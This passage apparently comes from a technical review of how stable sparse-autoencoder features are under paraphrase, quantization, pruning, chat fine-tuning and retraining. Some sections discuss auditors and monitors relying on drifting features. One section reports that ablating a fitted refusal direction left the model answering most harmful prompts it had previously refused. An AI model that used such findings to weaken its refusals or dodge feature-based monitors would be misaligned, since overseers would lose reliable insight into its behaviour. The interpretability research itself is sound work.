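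Huang and colleagues also found that rare-feature sensitivity fell from 0.672 to 0.647 when they widened SAEs on Gemma 2 9B from 16,384 to 65,536 features, which is consistent with the decline Tian and colleagues reported. They kept k at 64, and the share of near-cutoff inputs stayed between 18% and 19%. The drop in sensitivity is small and rests on three SAEs per width, but the active budget can't explain it because k was fixed.

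The choice of test cases is a likelier reason for the disagreement about the number of active features than the SAE type is. Tian and colleagues use JumpReLU for their largest SAEs, but they saw the same general trend across seven designs, including TopK. Their method starts mainly from a feature's strongest activations and uses new texts that imitate those. An SAE that lets more features through has a lower cutoff for these texts to clear. Huang and colleagues count every activation, including the weak ones that get through only when more features can be active. Both results can be true, because strong activations can become safer as the number of active features grows while the average activation becomes more fragile.

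### When features don't compete for places

JumpReLU prevents one feature from displacing another, but a small change in a score near the threshold can still switch a feature on or off. If the SAE in the opening example used JumpReLU with every threshold at 0.505, the first two features would be active at the start, and raising the third score to 0.52 would switch the third on without switching the second off. The code would still jump by 0.52, and the second feature would still switch off if its own score fell by 0.01.

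Huang and colleagues checked this on a public JumpReLU SAE for Gemma 2 9B, using 9,174 cases in which a feature was active on a source text. In the 10% of cases closest to the threshold, the feature dropped out on the paraphrase 61.8% of the time, compared with 1.5% in the 10% farthest from it. So proximity to a cutoff predicts dropout whether or not features compete.

The same data show that paraphrasing does more than shift feature scores at random. In the tenth of features closest to the threshold, the average score fell from 0.10 above it to 0.34 below. Average margins fell in every other group too, by between 0.4 and 1.0. Some fall is expected, since features were sampled because they were active on the source text, and cases picked for high scores tend to score lower on a second measurement. But in the group closest to the threshold, the typical shift was several times larger than the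 margin, whereas a shift of 0.02 was enough in the opening example. In many of these cases, the feature's support in the hidden state probably weakened noticeably.

In Bolik and colleagues' "yellow shovel" experiment, adding adjectives typically switched off between 20% and 60% of the features that had been active on the noun. Among the lost features that had been detectable in earlier layers, about 80% had scores near zero on the noun at the point of loss, and few had strongly negative scores. The adjective seems to have removed support for these features without pushing the hidden state against them. Bolik and colleagues doubted that absorption was the main explanation, because Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to reduce it, showed similar losses.

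### Training features to hold their rank

If features drop out because their scores fall behind those of others on a paraphrase, training can penalise exactly that. Huang and colleagues call their method pairwise rank stabilisation. It adds a term to the usual reconstruction loss, computed on pairs of a source text x and its paraphrase x′. For each feature i that is active on x, the term compares the feature's score on the paraphrase, a_i(x′), with a benchmark B:

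L_rank = λ · mean over i of max(0, γ − (a_i(x′) − B))

The benchmark comes from the runners-up, the R features ranked just below the cutoff on the paraphrase:

B = τ (log Σ_j exp(a_j(x′)/τ) − log R)

This is a soft average of their scores, weighted towards the highest. The penalty is zero once feature i scores at least γ above B. The chosen settings were R = 8, γ = 0.01, τ = 1 and λ = 0.004.

Suppose a feature active on the source text scores 0.30 on the paraphrase, and B is 0.48. The penalty before weighting by λ is 0.01 + 0.18 = 0.19, and training raises the feature's score and lowers those of the runners-up. The features that hold the top places on the paraphrase don't enter the formula. The loss therefore brings a lost feature level with the runners-up but doesn't directly push it past the cutoff, although the two are almost the same when many scores are close to the cutoff.

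Huang and colleagues compared this with several other losses on the SAE with 12,288 features and k = 128. Each row is an average over five training runs. The baseline's rare-feature sensitivity was 0.585.

| Added loss | What it rewards | Change in rare-feature sensitivity (points) | Reconstruction error | Features that ever fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 0.880 | 96.7% |
| Rank stabilisation | Source features outscoring runners-up on the paraphrase | +12.3 | 0.888 | 96.7% |
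| Paraphrase consistency | The same active set on both texts | +7.1 | 0.886 | 96.6% |
| Rare-band margin | Rare features clearing the cutoff by more | −2.3 | 0.819 | 97.3% |
| Contrastive alignment | Agreement between the codes of paired texts | −8.0 | 0.881 | 96.8% |
| Global margin | A wide gap at the cutoff on every input | −15.6 | 3.584 | 73.2% |

Widening the gap everywhere quadrupled the reconstruction error and left more than a quarter of the dictionary unused. Two gentler losses aimed at the same gap changed sensitivity by half a point or less.

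The comparison casts doubt on Huang and colleagues' proposal to use the share of near-cutoff inputs as a warning sign. The global margin loss cut that share from 54.0% to 26.8%, but sensitivity fell. Rank stabilisation left the share almost unchanged at 54.4%, and sensitivity rose. SAEs trained on only 200,000 tokens had more near-cutoff inputs than those trained on 10 million (66.5% compared with 54.0%) but much better rare-feature sensitivity (0.793 compared with 0.585). Although a feature's own margin helps predict whether that feature will drop out, the share of near-cutoff inputs is a poor guide to how sensitive an SAE's features are.

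The gain of 12.3 points is also inflated, because it comes from the best of 16 settings tried on the same 148 pairs. The other settings gained between 4.9 and 11.3 points. Huang and colleagues therefore fixed the chosen setting and tested it on 1,712 pairs from 856 texts that they hadn't used to choose it. Sensitivity rose from 0.467 to 0.555, and this gain of 8.83 points is the more reliable figure. They didn't test paraphrase consistency on these texts, so it is unclear how much rank stabilisation improves on that simpler method.

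Rank stabilisation barely worsens reconstruction, but it may make features less specific. In the control with unrelated texts, it raised the share of rare features that stayed active on the true paraphrase from 69.0% to 75.5%, and the share active on a paraphrase of some other text from 45.2% to 50.7%. The gap between these shares, which reflects how well the features distinguish related from unrelated text, grew by only one point, well within the variation between training runs. Most of the improvement on this check could therefore come from features that fire more readily on any text. Huang and colleagues mention a separate audit in which false positives on unrelated text stayed low, but they give no figures for it.

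Results on other models were weaker. Rare-feature sensitivity rose by 1.7 points on Qwen 2.5 1.5B, where it was already 0.929, and fell by 0.8 points on Gemma 2 9B. At layer 10 of GPT-2, with less training data, it rose by 5.2 points. Both training and testing used averaged hidden states and paraphrases by GPT-4o. Nobody has shown that the method makes features more stable when they are computed for each token, which is how an auditor would normally read them.

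### Other training for stable features

Most other methods use a contrastive loss, which rewards an SAE for giving related inputs more similar codes than unrelated ones. An SAE that gives every input the same code therefore gets no reward. The methods differ mainly in which inputs they treat as related.

In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) use neighbouring tokens for the contrastive loss, reasoning that the topic of a passage changes slowly while its grammar changes from word to word. They apply the loss to a fifth of the dictionary, which is meant to capture meaning, and leave the other features to capture the rest. To measure smoothness, they divide each active feature's largest jump between neighbouring tokens by how far the hidden state moved, so lower values are smoother. On Gemma 2 2B, the features under the contrastive loss averaged 0.10, compared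 with 0.15 for the matching part of a Matryoshka SAE. But the remaining features were less smooth, at 0.15 compared with 0.12, and the average for the whole dictionary barely changed, at 0.13 compared with 0.14. Reconstruction was equally good in both. The loss therefore concentrated the stable features in a known part of the dictionary, which helps an auditor, who can then read only that part.

The main experiments did not test whether features stay stable under paraphrase, and smoothness within a text does not establish that they do. Smoothness can also keep features active too long. When Bhalla and colleagues joined unrelated passages, some features kept firing after the subject had changed. The researchers suggest that the model itself retains earlier context. A monitor using those features would still report the earlier topic.

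*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) questions the premise, observing that conceptual features often fire at scattered positions in a text rather than continuously. It instead proposes training the SAE on the average hidden state of a whole span. Such an SAE would suit the averaged inputs in Huang and colleagues' test better than one trained on single tokens.

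The cross-language loss that Bogdanov and Huang tested helped most where the ordinary SAE already had a moderate share of active features in common between two languages. Where that share was between 15% and 60%, the loss made swaps less disruptive in 83% of the layers tested. Above 60%, it did so in only 6%, and below 15% it had no consistent benefit. The loss seems to strengthen agreement that already exists in the model's hidden states more than it creates new agreement.

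That may help explain why contrastive alignment lowered rare-feature sensitivity on GPT-2. A loss on the similarity of whole codes can be reduced by making the strongest features agree, which doesn't help a weak feature near the cutoff. Capacity is another possible cause. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which applies contrastive losses to neighbouring patches of video, notes that these losses compete with reconstruction for the SAE's limited number of active features. The weight on the contrastive term then sets the trade-off between the two.

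*Generative Models* (2026) describes an older method, the denoising autoencoder, which receives a corrupted copy of its input and learns to rebuild the clean original. An SAE could train this way on hidden states with random noise added, but that might be the wrong kind of noise because it barely changes any single feature's score, whereas a paraphrase or an adversarial token may change a few scores a lot. Using a paraphrase's hidden state as the corrupted copy would target these large changes more directly, but it might teach the SAE to ignore genuine differences in wording.

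Adversarial training would go further by searching at each step for the edit that most disrupts the code, then penalising that disruption. Repeating a token search throughout training would take a lot of compute. It would also have the same weakness as the adversarial tests, since some of the edits it found would change the text's meaning. No one seems to have published measurements of feature stability in SAEs after either denoising or adversarial training. Work on stability in SAE training has often had a different aim, such as agreement between training runs in *Aligned Training* (2026).

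## What compression and fine-tuning of the model do to its features

The tests so far changed the text or the SAE but kept the language model the same. In practice, the model often changes too. A developer may label an SAE's features on the original model, then compress that model to run on cheaper hardware or fine-tune it into a chat assistant. The SAE still produces a code for every token, but the labels may no longer describe what its features represent.

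To measure this, Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, keeps the SAE and the text fixed and changes only the model's weights. Let x_t be a feature's activation on token t in the original model, and y_t its activation on the same token in the compressed one. The feature's survival score is the correlation between the two:

c = Σ(x_t − x̄)(y_t − ȳ) / √(Σ(x_t − x̄)² · Σ(y_t − ȳ)²)

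A feature counts as surviving if c is above 0.9, degraded if c is between 0.5 and 0.9, and damaged if c is below 0.5. Duan scores only features that fire on more than 0.1% of tokens in the original model. That leaves 7,144 of the 16,384 features in a public SAE for Gemma 2 2B, and 5,688 of 32,768 in one for Pythia-70M, a small research model.

### Rounding weights to fewer bits

Quantization stores each weight at lower precision. Duan uses the simplest version, which rounds each weight to the nearest point on an evenly spaced grid. With b bits, the step between grid points is the largest weight in a group divided by 2^(b−1) − 1. If the largest weight is 0.7, the step at 4 bits is 0.7/7 = 0.1, so a weight of 0.34 becomes 0.3 and a weight of 0.04 becomes zero. At 8 bits the step is about 0.0055, and 0.34 becomes roughly 0.342.

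The table shows how many active features survived. Perplexity, the usual metric for a compressed model, is the exponential of the model's average next-token loss, so lower is better.

| Bits | Gemma: survived | Gemma: damaged | Gemma: perplexity | Pythia: survived | Pythia: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.1% | 0% | +2.6% | 98.3% | +1.0% |
| 7 | 81.3% | 0% | −5.6% | 86.3% | +2.3% |
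| 6 | 51.3% | 0% | +4.0% | 62.4% | +14.7% |
| 5 | 27.7% | 5.9% | +17.7% | 38.0% | +71.2% |
| 4 | 12.4% | 54.7% | +46.1% | 14.5% | +371.1% |

At 7 bits, Gemma's perplexity improved while 18.7% of its active features degraded, so a developer who checked only perplexity would have missed the damage. The improvement recurred in five random samples of text and in a second test that gave the model up to 2,048 tokens of context. In the second test, perplexity also improved at 6 bits, where only about half of the features survived.

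The improvement may be partly an artefact of the setup. Before compression, Gemma's perplexity was 458, while that of Pythia, which is about 30 times smaller, was 68. The two models split text into different tokens, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, and Duan notes that cutting the text into short blocks inflates them. But even with longer context, Gemma's perplexity was 46. When a model predicts this badly, a small disturbance can improve its predictions for reasons that have little to do with good compression. The Pythia result is safer evidence for Duan's general claim. Rounding to 7 bits raised Pythia's perplexity by only 2.3% but degraded 13.7% of its features.

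The contrast is also partly due to the threshold. Between 8 and 7 bits, Gemma's average correlation fell only from 0.966 to 0.943, but survival fell by 18 percentage points because many features fell below 0.9. At 6 bits the median feature scored 0.903, so a slightly higher cutoff would have counted most features as failures. Duan varied the cutoff for Pythia at 6 bits and got survival rates of 80.1% at 0.8, 62.4% at 0.9 and 44.4% at 0.95. The decline with fewer bits is robust, but the survival percentages depend on the cutoff.

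### What a degraded feature can still do

A degraded feature may have stopped firing on anywhere from a fifth to almost three-quarters of its original tokens. Suppose a feature fires with equal strength on 20 of 2,000 tokens. If compression switches it off on four of them, c is 0.89, just inside the degraded band. If compression switches it off on 15, c is 0.498 and the feature counts as damaged.

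The feature may also have lost none of its 20 activations. If they vary in strength, with a standard deviation of half their mean, and compression shuffles those strengths at random among the same 20 tokens, c is about 0.80. A monitor that checks only whether the feature is on would detect no change.

A feature can also lose its weak activations and still count as surviving, because strong activations dominate the correlation. If ten of the activations have strength 10 and the other ten have strength 1, the feature could lose all ten weak ones and still have a correlation of 0.995. Measuring both the correlation and how often each feature stays on would separate these cases. Duan doesn't report that count, and leaves open whether the changes would affect steering or auditing.

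A layer's depth matters more than Duan suggests. The main results come from one layer per model. For Pythia, Duan repeated the test at layer 2 and concluded that the pattern also holds there. Survival does decline at layer 2, but at lower bit widths than at layer 4. At 6 bits, 99.95% of features survived at layer 2, compared with 62.4% at layer 4. At 5 bits, the figures were 94.7% and 38.0%. Rounding errors accumulate as the signal passes through more layers, which would explain some of the difference. Each layer also has its own SAE, and one may be more sensitive than the other. Whatever the cause, a survival rate measured at one layer is a poor estimate for another.

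Plain rounding also does more damage at low precision than methods designed to limit rounding error, such as the common quantizers GPTQ and AWQ. These would probably preserve more features at the same number of bits, but Duan did not test them. The 12.4% survival rate at 4 bits is therefore not a reliable estimate for a carefully quantized 4-bit model.

*Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) found that heavily quantized small models can still write rare words that they can no longer define. It suggests that one blurred feature may still be readable, but a definition draws on many features at once, and their errors could add up. This explanation would fit Duan's result, but it is a conjecture because the study did not examine the models' internal representations.

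### Strong features and weak ones

Duan used features' behavior in the original model to predict which would survive at 6 bits. A classifier using four simple statistics reached an AUROC of 0.92 on Pythia and 0.97 on Gemma. The best single predictor was peak activation, the strongest value a feature reached on any token. On Pythia, 13% of features in the lowest quarter by peak activation survived, compared with 96% in the highest quarter. On Gemma, the rates were 5% and 92%.

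According to Duan, rounding disturbs every feature's signal, but strong signals stand out above the disturbance. This resembles the finding on paraphrases, where features far from the cutoff rarely dropped out. The classifier's individual weights are less informative because one of the four statistics, the logarithm of the peak-to-mean ratio, equals the difference between two of the others. The fitting procedure could therefore divide the weight among these three in many ways.

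Pruning, which deletes weights instead of rounding them, harmed mostly the same features as rounding did. Duan removed the smallest 16% to 18% of weights, an amount chosen to raise perplexity about as much as rounding to 6 bits did. The features that failed under rounding and those that failed under pruning had a Jaccard overlap of 0.86 on Pythia and 0.79 on Gemma. If the two methods had harmed features independently, the overlaps would have been about 0.24 and 0.37. On Gemma, pruning harmed more features than rounding did, which limits how high the overlap can be. The 0.79 is close to that limit, so practically every feature that failed under rounding also failed under pruning.

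Some of this agreement follows from how the methods work, since coarse rounding also sets the smallest weights to zero. But weak features may also be vulnerable to any disturbance, not just compression. If so, adding random noise to the hidden state, equal in size to the shift caused by compression, should harm the same features. Duan didn't run that control or report how far compression moved the hidden states. We therefore can't tell from the results whether the compressed model represents a concept less clearly or the SAE magnifies a small shift.

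### Retraining the autoencoder on a pruned model

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) had studied pruning earlier, in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, using a different definition of survival. They trained one SAE on the original model and another on the pruned model, then compared the decoder directions. They counted a feature as surviving if it and some feature in the other SAE were each other's nearest match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

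This measures whether the pruned model's own dictionary contains a similar direction, while Duan's score measures whether the old SAE gives the same reading on the same token. A feature whose direction remains but fires on different text can pass the first test and fail the second. An auditor who reuses a labelled SAE needs Duan's score.

Borobia and colleagues compared two ways of choosing which weights to delete. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights. Wanda multiplies each weight's size by the typical strength of its input and removes the weights with the lowest results, so it can keep a small weight that has a strong input. With 30% of weights deleted, 79% of features in Gemma 2 2B survived Wanda and 21% survived magnitude pruning. In Gemma 3 1B, the figures were 67% and 52%.

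In Gemma 2 2B, magnitude pruning also harmed the model's predictions much more than Wanda did, so it is unsurprising that fewer features survived it. In Gemma 3 1B, however, more features survived Wanda even though it raised perplexity from 64 to 822, while magnitude pruning raised it only to 333. Duan found features degrading while perplexity held steady, and the Gemma 3 1B result is another reason not to infer feature survival from perplexity, or the reverse.

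The most surprising finding of Borobia and colleagues was that rare features survived better than common ones.

| Model and pruning | Rarest fifth of features | Most frequent fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, magnitude 30% | 76.0% | 14.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B, Wanda 30% | 85.2% | 35.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B, magnitude 30% | 26.5% | 13.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B, Wanda 30% | 86.7% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Wanda 50% | 91.3% | 22.9% |

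They hypothesise that common features rely on weights that many features share, while rare ones rely on more specialised weights that pruning is less likely to disrupt all at once.

The pattern may also come from the SAEs' starting directions. Borobia and colleagues used seed 0 as the reference for the pruning comparisons, so both SAEs in a pair apparently started from the same random directions. A feature that training barely moves will then match its counterpart whatever pruning did to the model. Rare features get fewer training updates, so they are the most likely to stay near their starting point. The shared start may also help explain why 50% to 80% of features matched across light pruning, while fewer than 4% matched between two SAEs trained on the same unpruned model from different random seeds. Borobia and colleagues take this gap as confirmation that they were measuring real effects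 of pruning. Comparing each feature's final direction with its initial one would show how much of the pattern the shared start accounts for.

Duan's results avoid this problem because there is only one SAE. They also show that features that fired more often were more likely to fail under both rounding and pruning. This agreement with Borobia and colleagues' experiment makes the pattern more credible, though Duan's filter excludes the rarest features.

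Rare features did badly in the paraphrase tests of Huang and colleagues, but those tests count every activation equally, whereas a correlation depends mostly on the strongest ones. A rare feature that kept its few strong activations but lost its weak ones could therefore score well on correlation and poorly on the paraphrase tests.

Borobia and colleagues also asked whether the surviving features matter more to the model's output. They took the 100 best-matched and the 100 worst-matched features, switched off each one separately, passed the SAE's reconstruction to the later layers, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The effects of the two groups differed by at most 1.2%, so the researchers concluded that survival does not predict causal importance.

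The design was very unlikely to detect a difference. As described, it compares the original model with a model running on the reconstruction with one feature removed. The measured change therefore includes the whole reconstruction error, which is the same for every feature. That error is large, since the SAEs left 36% to 41% of the variance unexplained in the unpruned models, and a single feature's effect would add little to it. Comparing the full reconstruction with the reconstruction minus one feature would isolate that effect. Without that comparison, the link between survival and importance remains unknown.

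### Good reconstruction with the wrong labels

Retraining an SAE for every compressed model takes a lot of compute, so several groups have tested whether the original SAE still works on the compressed model. They mostly measure how well it reconstructs that model's hidden states, which doesn't establish whether its feature labels still apply.

An SAE's reconstruction error is not a reliable measure of whether its feature labels still apply after the model is altered. Suppose an SAE has two features, one labeled "anger" with direction (1, 0) and one labeled "sport" with direction (0, 1). If an angry text produces the hidden state (2, 0) in the original model and (0, 2) in the altered one, the SAE reconstructs both perfectly, but the altered state activates "sport" instead of "anger". If the altered model instead adds a third dimension and produces (2, 0, 1.5), reconstruction gets worse because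 the SAE misses the new component, but the text still correctly activates "anger".

Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) used the pruning method Wanda to delete half the weights in GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B (*On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*). The SAE trained on the original Gemma explained 86.7% of the variance in the pruned model's main hidden state, compared with 88.3% for an SAE trained on the pruned model. The original SAE also did comparably or better on many of the SAEBench metrics. They conclude that retraining may be unnecessary. That seems right for reconstruction, but they did not compare individual features before and after pruning.

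An SAE can reconstruct a model's hidden states well even when pruning has badly damaged the model. When Borobia and colleagues deleted half the weights of Gemma 3 1B with Wanda, its perplexity rose from 64 to about 34,000, so it could no longer predict text usefully. Google's public SAE for the original model still left only 2.4% of the variance unexplained, compared with 1.1% before pruning. Borobia and colleagues take this as evidence that developers can keep using existing SAEs on models pruned this way. But in a model this badly damaged, there is no reason to trust that a feature still tracks its concept.

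### From base model to chat model

Fine-tuning trains a model further on new data, for instance to turn a base model, which only continues text, into a chat model that follows instructions. Early evidence on whether SAEs still work after fine-tuning was encouraging. In *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (July 2024) trained SAEs on the base and chat versions of several models and swapped them. The chat version of Mistral 7B had a loss of 1.80 with the base SAE, 1.78 with the chat SAE and 1.70 with no SAE. A similar swap worked for Qwen 1.5 0.5B.

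Applying the base model's SAE to the chat model failed for the first-generation Gemma 2B, whose base and chat weights differ unusually widely. It also failed on the fewer than 1% of tokens with exceptionally large hidden states, mostly start-of-text markers and some line breaks. Kissane and colleagues fixed the second problem for Mistral by training the base SAE on another 5 million tokens from the chat model, compared with 800 million in the original training. They studied only middle layers and left the comparison of individual features to future work.

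Other groups soon reported good transfer for Gemma 2. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), putting the same SAE into Gemma 2 2B raised the base model's loss by 0.863 and the chat model's by 0.886. *Gemma Scope* (2024), the paper behind Google's public SAEs, found that base SAEs harmed the predictions of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B only slightly more than SAEs trained on that version did. The gap looked worse in unexplained variance than in loss. The paper suggests that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly existing features fire, and adds some chat-specific features that have little effect on predicting the next token. A base SAE would miss those features, which would worsen its reconstruction without affecting the loss much.

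An SAE can miss a component that matters to an auditor even if the omission has little effect on average loss. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared base SAEs for Gemma with versions trained further on chat data and found similar losses. But the two differed in how well they reconstructed the refusal direction, which is the direction in the hidden state that governs whether the model declines a request. The chat-trained version achieved a cosine similarity of 0.98 and the base version 0.86. In squared length, the chat-trained SAE captured the equivalent of 96% of the direction and the base SAE 74%. Refusal is one of the main behaviors that chat training adds, so a base SAE is most likely to be incomplete there.

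### Old features in new places

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same features fire when a base model's SAE reconstructs the chat model well. They used six models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, training SAEs with 65,536 features and an active budget of 100 on the base models and then applying them to the chat versions. Switching from web text to chat text raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching to the chat model's hidden states added another 2–3%, so most of the lost accuracy came from the change of text rather than the change of weights.

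They then ran both versions of each model on identical web text and picked out the tokens on which the two hidden states had a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer. On these tokens, the Jaccard overlap between the base and chat models' active features was only 0.1 to 0.5. With 100 active features per model, the two shared about 18 to 67. Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift, meaning that fine-tuning changes when existing features fire instead of creating new ones.

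Low overlap was to be expected on these tokens because Galichin and colleagues chose them for their differing hidden states, which even a perfect SAE should encode differently. The SAE's reconstruction was closer to the chat model's hidden state than the base model's hidden state was, with 30% to 70% of the squared error, so the new set of features captures something real about how the chat model differs. Galichin and colleagues don't give the overlap on the other 83% to 87% of tokens, so the typical amount of drift is unclear.

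As an example, they studied refusal in Gemma 2 2B. In both the base and chat models, they found the 64 features whose activation rose most on harmful instructions compared with harmless ones. Only five features appeared on both lists. An auditor who used the base model to choose features for detecting harmful requests would mostly be monitoring the wrong ones in the chat model.

Galichin and colleagues tested whether the features matter by combining each set into a single direction, with weights fitted to approximate the chat model's refusal direction. Removing the direction built from the chat model's features cut the share of safe responses to harmful prompts from 100% to about 10%, while removing the one built from the base model's features cut it only to about 70%. Adding the first direction made the model refuse about half of harmless requests, compared with under 5% for the second.

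This shows that the chat model's 64 features together contain much more of what drives refusal than the base model's do. It doesn't show that each of them is a refusal feature, because the fitting step fit both combinations to the known answer. Galichin and colleagues also read the chat model's hidden state at the end of its conversation template and the base model's at a plain line break, so some of the difference between the lists may come from the format. Running the chat model on the plain format would separate the effect of the format from that of the weights.

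Changes in feature activation can be useful for comparing two models. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, applied an SAE trained on the GPT-4o base model to fine-tuned versions of it. According to Galichin and colleagues' account of that work, features for a misaligned persona already existed in the base model and grew stronger when fine-tuning used harmful content. Such changes mislead auditors only if they examine the fine-tuned model alone and assume that each feature still fires where it used to.

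An SAE trained on the base model can't establish that fine-tuning creates no new features, because its dictionary is fixed and any new concept must be described with old features or left out. A crosscoder instead learns one dictionary for both models, with a separate decoder direction for each. If a feature's direction in the base model is close to zero, the feature looks as if fine-tuning introduced it. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) found that the sparsity penalty can make an old feature look new by shrinking its base direction to zero, even though the feature helps explain the base model's activations. To correct for this, the paper measures how much of the feature's direction in the chat-tuned model is needed to reconstruct the base model's activations, and calls the feature new only if almost none is needed.

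Neither Duan nor Galichin and colleagues tested whether the feature labels still fit after the model was altered. Automated scoring could test this without any retraining, by comparing how accurately the old labels predict activations in the original and altered models. A label is still usable if it predicts well, even if the feature's correlation has fallen to 0.8. Otherwise it needs rewriting, however good the reconstruction is.

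## Whether the same features return when the autoencoder is retrained

Retraining an SAE tests whether its features depend on the training run, just as paraphrasing tests whether they depend on the wording of the text. Training starts from random weights, so two runs on identical hidden states can produce different dictionaries. A second run should also find any feature that stands for something the language model represents, so a feature that appears in only one run may be a product of that run's starting weights.

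Retraining is not a conclusive test of whether a feature describes the model accurately. An accurate feature may be missing from the new dictionary because a dictionary has room for only some of the possible features. Even a feature that returns every time may reflect a bias common to all SAEs of that type.

### Matching two dictionaries

An SAE's features have no natural order, so researchers match features between SAEs by the cosine similarity of their directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Suppose one SAE has the features "anger" (1, 0) and "sport" (0, 1), and a second has the features P (0.96, 0.28) and Q (0.8, 0.6).

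| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| "anger" | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| "sport" | 0.28 | 0.60 |

The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Here it pairs "anger" with P and "sport" with Q, for a total of 1.56 instead of 1.08. At the usual similarity threshold of 0.7, only "anger" counts as having returned.

A simpler rule matches each feature to its nearest neighbour, even if several features share it. Q would then count as a match for "anger", at 0.80, even though P matches it better. On real SAEs the two rules give almost the same results.

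Two directions with a similarity of 0.7 share only about half their squared length, so matched features can still differ considerably. A similarity of 0.7 is still far above chance, since in a hidden state with 768 dimensions, the closest of 32,768 random directions would typically have a similarity of about 0.15.

### How many features return

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares two SAEs trained on one layer of Pythia 160M. Each had 32,768 features and was trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the random seed differed. A feature counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched those of the same feature in the other SAE with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of features were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

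After seven more SAEs were trained on Pythia, making nine in total, about 35% of an SAE's features had no match in any of the other eight. If every feature had an independent 42% chance of returning in each run, only about 1% would be missing from all eight. So the failures to match are concentrated in certain features, which almost never return.

Some of these unmatched features are easy to interpret. One was labeled "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", and this label predicted its activations well (a score of 0.865). Its counterpart in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and an unrelated label. A single run therefore misses some interpretable features that another run would find.

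Overlap fell as SAEs got wider and as the active budget k rose, but it increased with longer training. Absorption is worse in sparser SAEs, so it should lessen as k rises. Paulo and Belrose therefore doubt that absorption is the main cause of the differences between runs.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Position*. They measure consistency as the average similarity across all one-to-one pairs of features, and report about 0.80 for a TopK SAE with 16,384 features, also on Pythia 160M. This is compatible with the 42%, because the average can be high even if many features fail to match. If 70% of features matched perfectly and 30% had a similarity of 0.33, the average would be 0.80. Song and colleagues also used narrower SAEs, compared only decoder directions, and chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency.

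In their breakdown by frequency, the rarest features had an average similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the most common, which is less encouraging for anyone interested in narrow topics. Matched features with more similar directions also tended to have more similar meanings. When a language model rated the similarity of their labels from 1 to 10, pairs with a directional similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, while the least similar pairs averaged 1.7.

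Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect agreement. Suppose an SAE reconstructs every hidden state perfectly from k features, and no two different k-feature codes produce the same hidden state. Then, with sufficiently varied data, any two such SAEs must have the same features, apart from their order and scale. In toy data with 16 true features in eight dimensions, the features of a TopK SAE closely matched the true ones, with an average similarity of 0.97.

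Real SAEs don't reconstruct perfectly, and nobody knows the right number of features. In another toy test, the SAE had twice as many features as the data. Its features matched the true ones with an average similarity of 0.95, but features from two runs matched each other with an average similarity of only 0.77. Both runs learned good versions of the true features, but their extra features differed.

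Song and colleagues want researchers to report consistency routinely. If the same features return after retraining, researchers can reuse their labels, and other groups can check findings that depend on particular features. Consistency also helps researchers choose k, which they can't do from reconstruction alone because it always improves as k increases.

### Different directions in the same region

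In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 to estimate how often each feature returns. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they returned in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% were unstable, meaning they returned in at most 5%.

The unstable features fired less often and responded more to surface form. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their labels, compared with 11.3% for stable features. Deleting unstable features did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than deleting a quarter as many stable ones, a ratio chosen to allow for the unstable features' lower frequency.

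Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that many unstable features come from different runs dividing up the same region in different ways. Suppose the model represents a concept in a plane. One run might cover the plane with three features pointing at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another with features at 60°, 180° and 300°. Each feature is then 60° from the nearest feature in the other run, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none of them match even though both sets cover the same plane.

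In a toy model, 20 features confined to a plane returned in only about a quarter of runs, while features outside the plane nearly always returned. In GPT-2, the region that best fitted one run's unstable features also fitted those of other runs well. But that region was large, with an effective size of 59% to 65% of the available dimensions, compared with about 80% for stable features. The explanation is plausible for some features, but Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that it may not cover all of them.

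### More data improves the features after the scores level off

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. With 25 to 50 million tokens, reconstruction and several other SAEBench scores were close to the reference in many settings. Other scores rose and fell without a steady trend.

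The features themselves took much longer to converge. The table shows the share of features in Gemma 2 2B that matched the reference under Paulo and Belrose's definition. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that limits the total number of active features across a batch of inputs, instead of the number for each input.

| Training tokens | ReLU | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28.4% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 41.1% | 16.9% |
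| 50 million | 47.3% | 28.9% |

A weaker test, which only checked whether a feature's encoder and decoder directions matched the same feature in the reference SAE, would have hidden this difference. Even at 5 million tokens, 66.6% of BatchTopK features met that standard, but most of them weren't very similar to their counterparts. In one ReLU example, a feature for medical topics, particularly cancer, was matched with a feature for mathematical expressions and code.

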